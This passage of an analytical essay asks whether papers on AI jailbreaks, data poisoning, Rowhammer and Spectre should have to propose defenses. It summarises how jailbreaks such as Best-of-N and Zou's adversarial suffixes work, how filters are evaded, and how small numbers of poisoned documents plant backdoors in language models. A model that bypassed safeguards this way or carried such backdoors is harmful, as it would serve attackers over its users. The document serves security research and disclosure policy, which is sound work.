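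Attackers can also learn from the paper, because it explains the general method, outlines the algorithm and gives a mathematical account of why it should work. The researchers withheld the attack strings and code, several efficiency improvements, the separate jailbreaks they used alongside the method, and detailed results on the companies' filters. They said they published as much as they did because no single patch would remove the weakness, skilled attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas, and defenders needed to know that better filters alone would not be enough.

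The test in which engineers tried to rebuild the attack is better evidence of the risk than most authors collect, but it doesn't show how far an attacker would get with software like Jailbreak Foundry.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) reported that one monitor of the recommended kind cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but that attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless messages, ten times as many as a filter that judged each message separately. So the institute had pointed defenders in a useful direction, and it was right to present monitoring as one layer among several, because a company that treated the advice as a finished defense would have been badly exposed.

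Some repairs are also too large for an attack paper to propose. CyberScoop reported on an earlier jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire system of safeguards instead of patching it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with findings that helped the company improve its protections.

### Details for auditors only

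MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published its jailbreak test in October 2026. The test collects known attacks and gives defenders a way to measure how well AI systems resist them. Because it introduces no new attacks, a rule requiring every attack paper to propose a defense would suit it poorly.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives each of the eight models an overall grade and reports how much less safe it became under attack. It also includes the scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates. MLCommons does not publish the list of attacks, the finished prompts, the code, the judge's exact configuration, or each model's results for particular kinds of harm. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine this material under controlled conditions. So far, one MLCommons member organization has reviewed the attack code.

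Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to refuse the exact test prompts, which would improve its grade without making it any safer. Operators choosing between models can therefore put more trust in the results. Secrecy also keeps attackers from looking up which attack works best on which model. That matters more than usual because all eight models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The developers can't repair copies that other people already have, so warning them in advance achieves less than warning a company that runs its own chatbot.

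The attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker can find many of them elsewhere. Keeping the list private probably protects the test more than it keeps attacks from criminals.

The drawback is that outsiders can't rerun the test or look for mistakes in it. The MLCommons team found one such mistake itself. It had used a version of the model Qwen 2.5 7B to write the prompts for one attack, and then tested the same model. The prompts might work unusually well on Qwen, which could make it look weaker than it is. The team reported the overlap and calculated that removing the attack would not change Qwen's grade. A reader who didn't know which attacks were in the test could not have found the problem or checked the calculation.

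Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. The team suggests that these models may be robust, may not have understood the altered prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Another researcher could begin to distinguish between these explanations by reading the answers, but would first need permission. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, avoids this problem by requiring open release of attack materials, but this also lets developers train on them.

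Defenders also lose useful information when results are withheld. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organizations that respond to it. MLCommons withheld these results because it could not yet calculate proper margins of error, and it expects to publish them in a later version.

Controlled access also needs someone to manage it. MLCommons can store the evidence and vet people who request it. Three doctoral students could show their hidden emails to a conference's reviewers, but they could hardly run an access program for years after they graduate.

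### When nobody answers

Mukhopadhyay and the UK institute both warned the companies before publishing, but got very different results. Unlike most researchers, the institute is part of a government and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI before.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outsiders often have nowhere to report a jailbreak. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs or had no such program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

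The available reporting routes can also prevent publication. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons through the two companies' reward programs, researchers had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing, without its consent, even flaws it had already fixed. A researcher who joined such a program to satisfy a conference's notification rule could end up with nothing to submit. Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks related to hacking, however, lets anyone report without a nondisclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the date, and tell other affected companies.

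This is an opinion piece, and Gleave runs an organization that tests models for developers, so both writers have a stake in how companies treat outside testers. But their account of the programs' terms is specific, and it suggests that a fair notification rule should accept a documented attempt to reach the company as enough, without requiring an answer or a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disagree with Google about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. They think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, sometimes blocking a whole class of attacks with a few examples. Google has said that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, reporting a jailbreak will seldom lead to a quick fix, but expecting one from the outsiders who found the flaw would be even less realistic.

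### How quickly others supply a defense

Mukhopadhyay describes designing a defense as the natural next step for other researchers. Two earlier attacks suggest that someone will often do this within weeks, though the defense may be narrow.

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced an automated way to find text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The added text usually looked like gibberish, which gave defenders an obvious thing to measure. Perplexity is a number that shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

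exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) )

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary sentences, so a filter can block any text that scores above a chosen limit.

Alon and Kamfonas posted a detector based on this idea about a month after the attack. They found that perplexity alone raised too many false alarms, but a classifier using both perplexity and length caught most of the attacks. A few days later, Jain and colleagues reported that perplexity filters caught every automated attack they tested. By October, little more than a month after the first defense appeared, Liu and colleagues had published AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreaks, and shown that it could get past perplexity filters.

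The second attack, Best-of-N jailbreaking, appeared in December 2024. It makes many random changes to a request until one version works, and with 10,000 attempts it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed a defense against it in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, which is dated January and went online in February.

Their filter uses a second model to check whether a prompt is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak. It runs the check 5 times if the second model is Claude and 25 times if it is the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It blocks the prompt if more than a third of the answers are "yes".

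The filter stopped all 1,045 successful jailbreaks that the Best-of-N team had released, both with Llama and with Claude. Armstrong and colleagues also reproduced the attack and tested the filter on 1,000 of their own successful jailbreaks. It stopped 99.8% of them with Llama and 99.9% with Claude. It wrongly blocked one of 250 ordinary prompts with Llama and none with Claude.

These are good results against a fixed set of prompts, but the attack depends on repeated attempts. In the reproduction, 26,946 of 795,000 altered prompts got a harmful answer from Llama. If 0.2% of those also got past the filter, about 54 would still work, and an attacker needs only one. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that their filter makes the attack about 500 times harder, which is valuable if correct. The few jailbreaks that got through were also fairly mild, such as a request for a misleading article about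 voting by mail. But nobody had written any of the prompts to fool this filter. Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the twelve defenses they retested later in 2025, though the filters they did test performed badly.

The sample of ordinary prompts is also too small for a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 250 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would be a serious nuisance on a busy service.

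Armstrong and colleagues could work quickly partly because two of them had proposed the basic idea of the defense in 2022, and partly because the Best-of-N team had released its successful prompts. They mostly tested an existing kind of defense on a new attack. Attack researchers could often do the same before publishing, which would delay them less than inventing a new defense.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking released much less, and the test by Sabolić and colleagues came about nine months later. Three of the seven people on that team had also co-written the attack paper. One case can't show that secrecy caused the delay, but withholding details does make it harder for outsiders to build and check a defense. Authors can reduce this difficulty by sharing the details privately with researchers who want to work on one.

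Attack researchers inside an AI company sometimes don't have to wait for another company to deploy a defense. Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack and possible defenses. One defense, which classified and modified prompts before the model saw them, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. When Anthropic published the work, it said it had put mitigations in place on its own systems. Its researchers could study the defense on the company's models and hand it to the colleagues who ran the product.

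The students have no such colleagues, and they can't count on outside researchers either. Zou's attack and Best-of-N worked on many of the best-known models, so plenty of researchers had a reason to respond. A flaw in two companies' email assistants might interest no one outside those companies.

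## Data poisoning papers whose fixes lay outside the model

Attack researchers can sometimes supply a working fix themselves. The clearest example is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes two ways to tamper with popular training datasets and proposes a remedy for each. The researchers also wrote some of the code for one of the remedies. Both remedies change how people collect and download data, so neither depends on making a model harder to fool.

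### Web addresses that change hands

Most earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and his colleagues asked whether an attacker could change the data in the first place.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. People training a model download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was published. By then, some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses.

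An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, for $60 a year, or at least 0.05% for $1,000. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it and some of the domains hosting its images had already lapsed.

Poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to control how a model labels a chosen picture. The team trained a model on its own copy of LAION-400M after swapping in 1,000 poisoned images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the data per target. The model gave the target picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. In a similar test, a filter for sexual content flagged the harmless target pictures about 90% of the time. Both rates are rough because each test had only ten targets.

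The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the data. It sent back an error message instead of a picture, and offered to return the domains to their former owners. It counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

### Snapshots at predictable times

The second weakness affects datasets built from Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, and editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, makes twice a month. Because the snapshot process was predictable, an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and change the text just beforehand. The snapshot would then keep the attacker's text even after editors corrected the live article.

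Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from public edit records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

### Checksums and delays

The remedy for the image lists is a checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file. The maintainer computes *H*(*x*) for each original picture *x* and publishes it with the address. Someone who later downloads a picture *x′* from that address keeps it only if

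*H*(*x′*) = *H*(*x*)

The team recommended SHA-256, a standard checksum. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same checksum, so attackers gain nothing from knowing how the defense works. Unlike a robust image classifier, a checksum only has to detect that something changed. This remedy therefore comes close to meeting the strongest form of a defense requirement, without a contest or months of expert testing.

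For Wikipedia, the team suggested taking the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors need Δ hours to catch a bad edit and the snapshot takes *T* hours, the share of articles this protects is about

1 − Δ/*T*

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposed that Wikimedia capture Wikipedia articles in random order, so that attackers could not time their edits to land just before an article was saved. Because a snapshot takes 24 hours and vandalism is caught in 2.5 hours on average, this would keep almost 90% of malicious edits out. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each article for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing the snapshot. The paper estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

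These figures are less certain than the case for checksums, because an attacker could repeat an edit after someone removes it, choose articles that few people watch, or make changes that look fine to human readers.

### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues notified Wikimedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 checksums of their images. The team also added an option to verify the checksums to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

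The advice also reached governments. In May 2025, US security agencies and international partners published guidance on protecting AI data, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance warns about both attacks, repeats the $60 figure and recommends cryptographic checksums.

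The main drawback is that harmless changes also fail the check, such as when a website shrinks its pictures or saves them in another format. The team had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures. A checksum that tolerates small changes would keep many of them, but attackers can design poisoned pictures to pass it.

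Requiring authors to propose a fix can't make anyone use it. LAION-400M's maintainers made the checksums optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Two older face datasets already had checksums, but of the six most popular download programs for each, the team found only one that could verify them. Three more datasets came out without checksums after the team posted its paper.

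Checksums also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer first downloaded it, so the team had to assume that the original list was clean.

IEEE S&P accepted this paper for 2024, but its reviewers wrote in the published meta-review that it could have discussed possible defenses more, such as ways to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones. They also complained that the attack worked only where standard protections were missing. The team replied that this described "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". Few attack papers offer defenders as much as this one did, so the criticism suggests that a vague expectation to address defenses is hard to meet.

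### The study of 250 documents

A checksum would not stop the attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The attacker writes the harmful documents before anyone collects them and never needs to change them, so every checksum would match.

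The study concerns backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

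One hundred documents were not enough for a reliable backdoor. With 250, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier research had assumed that attackers would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used. In fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

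Souly and colleagues proposed no defense. They suggested that developers could filter data before training or search the finished model for backdoors, and noted that further training on clean text slowly weakened one type of backdoor. They asked for more research on defenses that still work when the number of poisoned documents is small and fixed.

### The reasons for publishing

The researchers acknowledged that their results might encourage attackers. They answered that the attack was already in the literature, that they had not shown a backdoor surviving the later stages of realistic training, and that they were withholding their code and data. Anthropic added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

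Anthropic also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. With jailbreaks, the developer releases the model first and the attacker then looks for weaknesses. This is a good reason to tell developers about poisoning early, though acting second helps them only if they can detect the poisoning.

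Later defense research shows how hard that is. *CSO-LLM* (2026) calculates that there are more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. One method, which ranks candidate phrases by how often they set off the bad behavior, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, while three gradient-based methods never found it. But the successful method needs a list of candidates, and a developer may not know what to put on it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies how to remove a backdoor but assumes the defender already knows the trigger.

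Searching the data for known poison can fail as well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a feed that produces a new poisoned document for every request. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, had captured some of the feed's output. The researchers collected 2,000 of the documents, and every defect they confirmed by hand appeared only once. A search for one of those defects would therefore miss all the other documents.

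The point about later training has become weaker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) reported that a backdoor could survive clean later training and make an AI agent run an attacker's command. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 250-document study. This time the team released its code. The paper proposed no new defense, but it discussed using more trustworthy data and checking an agent's actions before they run, which doesn't require the developer to know the trigger.

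The effects of other kinds of poison seem to fade. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor. The largest models kept less than 15% of the effect after later training.

### When nobody controls the whole problem

Graf and colleagues mainly studied whether poison could reach training data through public comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, and multiplied three estimates:

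3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first number is the share of web pages with detected comments. The second is the chance that an inserted comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one widely studied training dataset, so the result is not as small as it may look.

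Different people control each of these numbers. Website owners could require commenters to log in, which would lower the first. Whoever extracts the text could remove comments, and developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Graf and colleagues suggest all three measures but test none. They could have tested comment removal on their simulated pages, but no research team could make millions of website owners change their settings.

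Authors in this position can still test existing defenses. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses common words as triggers, and reports that poisoned and clean samples had largely overlapping scores on a standard type of data filter. Developers learn from this that the filter is a poor safeguard against the attack, which is useful to know even without a replacement.

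### Poisoning as protection

The poisoners in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021; published at ICLR 2022) are people trying to protect their privacy, whereas in the earlier examples the poisoner was the person to stop.

Some companies collect photos from the web to train facial recognition systems. Fawkes, a free program with more than 500,000 downloads, slightly alters users' photos before they post them. A model trained on the altered photos is supposed to misidentify the user in ordinary pictures, such as those from a security camera. LowKey is a similar tool.

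Both tools worked against a standard model with no defenses, which misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the tools on other people's photos and trained a new model on the results. This model recognized protected users about as well as it recognized everyone else. They also built a detector that identified altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

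A company could also defeat Fawkes by waiting for a newer facial recognition model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the model it had been designed against. The April 2021 update did better, but it failed against a model that had come out a month earlier. The update also didn't protect people who had already used the first version. When half of a person's photos had the old protection and half the new, a model that the new version could otherwise fool completely was wrong only 6% of the time.

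Users can't alter a photo again after a company has copied it, so their protection has to defeat every model the company might use later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that no tool of this kind could provide lasting protection, and recommended legislation instead.

Their paper is hard to classify. They follow the usual terms in poisoning research, calling the person who alters the photos the attacker and the company that trains the model the defender, but they point out that this is odd. The paper shows how a company could defeat Fawkes, so it is an attack paper if Fawkes is the system under study. It is a defense paper if that system is the facial recognition model, because it shows how to make the model resist poisoning.

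*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) presents a way to ruin a model's training data and suggests that social media companies could use the same method to protect their users from facial recognition.

A rule that required only "a defense" would handle these papers badly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could have satisfied it with their training method, which helps the companies that Fawkes users are trying to avoid. If reviewers had required better protection for the users, the team would have had no technical fix to offer, and the rule could have blocked their warning that Fawkes would stop working. Some people may have posted photos only because they trusted Fawkes, and they needed that warning.

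A conference could avoid much of this by asking who relies on the system and what they would gain from the paper. People who use Fawkes would gain a reason to stop relying on it. Reviewers would still have to use judgment when a paper affects groups with opposing interests.

### When authors can supply a fix

Three conditions made the checksum possible. The flaw had a specific cause, since nobody was checking that the pictures had stayed the same. The maintainers could publish checksums, and the people running the download software could verify them. Reviewers could also check the remedy by changing a file and seeing whether the program rejected it. The other cases meet these conditions less well:

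| Problem | Specific cause | Who could change it | How to check a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains | Nobody verifies the pictures | Maintainers and users of the dataset | Change a file and see if the program rejects it |
| Wikipedia snapshots | Predictable timing | Wikimedia | Estimate the effect from past edits |
| Poisoned comments | Anyone can post text that crawlers collect | Website owners, crawler operators and developers, each in part | Run simulated comments through the filters |
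| 250 documents | None known beyond the model's ability to learn from few examples | Developers, with no known complete fix | Test many backdoors, without ruling out others |
| Altered photos | Users can't update copied photos | Nobody on the users' side | Impossible for future models |

When a fix meets the conditions, authors can propose something specific, and reviewers can judge it without guessing how hard someone tried to break it. The fix may still be burdensome or unpopular, as the discarded pictures show.

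Whether a paper should have to propose a defense can also depend on which part of the problem researchers try to fix. The doctoral students can't repair the companies' language models, but the two companies control a specific feature that lets the email assistant forward mail without asking. The students could build a small copy of the assistant, add a confirmation step outside the model, and show that no message leaves without the user's approval. Users might find the step annoying or approve requests without reading them, so the students would have to report how often it interrupts ordinary work.

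## Attacks without complete fixes in hardware security and cryptography

Hardware researchers and cryptographers have debated attacks and fixes for longer than AI researchers have, and they have often published attacks that had no complete fix. Three cases show what happened after publication.

### Rowhammer and PARA

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly opening one row makes the charge in neighboring rows leak faster. If the row is opened often enough before the next refresh, bits in the neighboring rows flip. A program can therefore corrupt data it has no permission to touch.

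The flaw now called Rowhammer affected 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Opening a row of memory as few as 139,000 times could flip a bit in an adjacent row, and a computer can open a row more than a million times between refreshes.

Kim and colleagues considered seven remedies. Refreshing all the memory more often would work, but the worst modules would then spend 11% to 35% of their time refreshing. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair mistakes, but the common kind can repair only one flipped bit in a 64-bit word, and one module had more than 180,000 words with two. Counting how often each row opens looked too expensive, because a system can have millions of rows.

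Their own proposal, PARA, needs no counters. Each time a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbors with a small probability *p*, choosing either neighbor with equal chance. So a given neighbor has a *p*/2 chance of a refresh each time. If an attack needs *N* openings, it succeeds only when the neighbor misses every one of those chances, which has a probability of

(1 − *p*/2)^*N*

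With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Openings needed to flip a bit (*N*) | Chance of failure in 64 milliseconds | Chance of failure in a year of constant attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.68% |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 200,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ |

In simulations, PARA slowed 29 programs by 0.197% on average and 0.745% at worst. The simulations used a *p* five times as high, to allow for rows with up to ten neighbors.

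PARA is about as good as an add-on defense can be. A reviewer can check the formula, and an attacker who knows exactly how PARA works still can't predict the random refreshes. But the result depends on *N*, which has fallen in newer memory. By 2020, other researchers had seen flips after about 45,000 openings. If opening a single row that often were enough, an attacker would have about an 8% chance of success in a year by the same calculation. Doubling *p* would cut that to about 1 in 70 billion but require more refreshes.

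But Kim and colleagues could not install PARA themselves. The memory controller needs information about which rows are physically next to each other, and the team had to ask manufacturers to disclose it. PARA also did not protect computers that people already owned. The team had left developing a real attack to future research. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), who learned about the flaw from the paper, soon built working attacks.

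Intel had been filing patent applications on the problem since 2012, so part of the industry had known about it for two years while companies went on selling vulnerable memory. This weakens the case that supporters of a defense requirement might make for keeping the paper private until manufacturers had adopted a fix.

### What manufacturers shipped

Computer makers first doubled the refresh rate through firmware updates, which made attacks harder but still possible. For DDR4, the next generation of memory, manufacturers relied on Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbors. They advertised the new memory as free of Rowhammer but did not publish the details of TRR. Some Intel memory controllers also seem to have adopted a variant of PARA, though nobody had independently tested it by 2020.

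In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tried the standard Rowhammer attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules and flipped no bits. They then worked out from the chips' behavior how TRR chose which rows to protect. It could track only a few, so an attacker could overwhelm it by opening many rows in turn, in some cases 19. Their automated tool found attacks of this kind that worked on 13 of the 42 modules and 5 of 13 phones. On the weakest module, the tool took 2.3 seconds to find a flip that an attacker could use to take control of the operating system.

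Like many of the image defenses, TRR did well against known attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

"TRRespass" proposed no new defense. The team told the affected companies about the attack in November 2019 and published in March 2020, warning that effective fixes would take time. A rule requiring a defense would have been hard to meet, because the manufacturers had kept TRR's design secret and outsiders could only have repaired their own reconstruction of it. If IEEE S&P had rejected the paper for lacking one, buyers would have believed for longer that their memory was safe. The team gave manufacturers a tool for testing new chips, which may be more useful than a hurried defense, although attackers can use it too.

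Manufacturers did improve TRR. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Phoenix* that the DDR5 version had considerably fewer blind spots, but they still bypassed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that the attack flipped bits on all 15 modules tested, which came from one manufacturer, and gained elevated privileges on an ordinary PC in 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate, one possible countermeasure, slowed the computer by 8.4%.

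AMD chose a different countermeasure, a more cautious refresh mode that new firmware for some of its Ryzen systems turns on by default. Antipov reports that this mode can reduce performance and make hand-tuned memory unstable. Antipov also reports that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident. That is somewhat reassuring after twelve years of published research on Rowhammer, though a victim might easily mistake a flipped bit for an ordinary fault.

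Graphics processors have the same problem. Amir (2026) noted in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defense for a year. Kim and colleagues had warned in 2014 that this type of error correction was not failsafe. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped enough bits to take control of a computer with error correction switched on. Their attack did not work on the newer NVIDIA processors they tried. They told NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and the company asked them to wait until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice.

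ACM CCS accepted the paper without a new defense. The paper tests the defense that customers were using, which meets the second form of the requirement, and includes a short discussion of possible repairs. Lin and colleagues suggest, for example, that administrators could watch for a jump in corrected errors, but they also explain that an attacker might avoid notice because the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Conferences that want a discussion of mitigations could use this as a model.

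A more complete fix may be coming. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has approved a system called PRAC that counts how often each row is opened, an approach Kim and colleagues had considered too expensive. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, upcoming memory will support PRAC, but current DDR5 systems do not. PRAC may also bring new problems, since *PVAC* (2026), which proposes a different way of counting, cites 2025 research on timing attacks against PRAC-based defenses.

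### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks on processors, Meltdown and Spectre. Both exploit the way modern processors save time by running instructions before determining whether those instructions should run. If a processor has run the wrong instructions, it discards the results. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can detect them by measuring how long later operations take.

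*Meltdown* (2018) used such traces to let any program read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed how to make a processor briefly run parts of another program that should not have run, revealing that program's secrets. The paper also demonstrated the attack in JavaScript, the language web pages use, so an attacker might only need someone to visit a website.

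A defense against Meltdown already existed. Some of the researchers behind the attack had built KAISER in 2017 to stop attackers from locating the kernel in memory. KAISER removes nearly all the kernel from the map of memory that the processor uses while it runs ordinary programs, so Meltdown has almost nothing to read. *Fallout* (2019) describes a consensus in academia and industry that KAISER stops Meltdown if correctly implemented. Linux developers who adapted it reported a typical slowdown of about 5%, and about 30% in their worst test.

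Spectre's discoverers could offer only partial countermeasures and expected a sound solution to require new processor designs. Processors could stop running past undecided branches in a program, but *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls this practice "the most important performance optimization" in processors that use it.

Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre on June 1, 2017. The companies and researchers planned to go public on January 9, 2018, but moved the date to January 3 because the press had begun to guess what was wrong. The companies had seven months to prepare, much longer than the 45 to 90 days that IEEE S&P once suggested. The date did not depend on having a complete fix.

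Other researchers soon found related attacks. In July 2018, "Speculative Buffer Overflows" introduced a variant that exploits a program's writes to memory instead of its reads. In 2019, "Fallout" showed how to read data that the kernel had just written. As late as 2023, "Penetrating Shields" referred to "a plethora of speculative execution attacks".

### If Spectre had needed a defense

If a conference had accepted the Meltdown paper because KAISER existed and rejected the Spectre paper because no similar defense did, attackers would have had to wait longer for a description of Spectre. The delay would have benefited computer users, especially those whose machines would never get a full repair.

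If Spectre had been kept secret, the secret might not have lasted long. According to *Speculative Buffer Overflows*, several researchers had independently found ways to leak data through speculative execution. The Meltdown paper would also have shown everyone else that work a processor discards leaves readable traces. Someone would probably have rediscovered Spectre and might not have warned Intel.

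Defenders would have lost time, because browser makers, operating system developers and people who write encryption software all had to change their own code, and no company could have briefed all of them in secret. New processors take years to design, so a late start would have delayed the lasting fixes too. Outside researchers could not have started work on defenses. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses against Spectre, shows that researchers were still working on the theory behind such defenses three years after the attack became public.

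The rule would also have rewarded luck. The Meltdown team had a defense because some of its members had earlier worried about a different attack. Having a defense was little indication of which paper was better or which flaw the public needed to know about more urgently.

The Spectre team could have met a weaker rule by honestly describing its partial countermeasures. Those countermeasures were worth having, which is consistent with Sethumadhavan's general argument about imperfect defenses.

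### How cryptographers replaced SHA-1

In cryptography, breaking a scheme counts as a full contribution, and other people usually design the replacement. Attacks on hash functions are one example. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a message of any length into a short code called a digest. Digital signature schemes typically sign the digest instead of the whole message. If an attacker can find a collision, such as a harmless contract and a fraudulent one with the same digest, a signature on the first will also be valid for the second.

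For a digest of *n* bits, an attacker who simply tries messages needs about

2^(*n*/2)

attempts to find a collision. SHA-1 has 160-bit digests, so this comes to 2^80. Cryptographers consider a hash function broken if someone finds a method that takes clearly fewer steps, even if nobody has enough computing power to carry it out.

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004. The next year, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than 2^80. Neither team had to design a better hash function to get its results published.

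NIST, the US standards agency, held two public workshops in response to the attacks, then decided to find a replacement hash function through an open competition. When NIST (2007) announced the competition, it acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a SHA-1 collision. It received 64 entries by October 2008 and accepted 51 for the first round. Cryptographers spent the next four years studying the candidates and trying to break them. A design called Keccak won in 2012 and became the SHA-3 standard in 2015. Researchers produced the first public SHA-1 collision in 2017, so the theoretical attack had given about twelve years' warning.

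If Wang's team had been required to propose a new hash function in its paper, nobody would have had reason to trust the function without years of the same scrutiny. The competition provided that scrutiny and set exact targets. Entrants had to make it hard to find a collision (two messages with the same digest), a message that matches a given digest, and a second message with the same digest as a given message.

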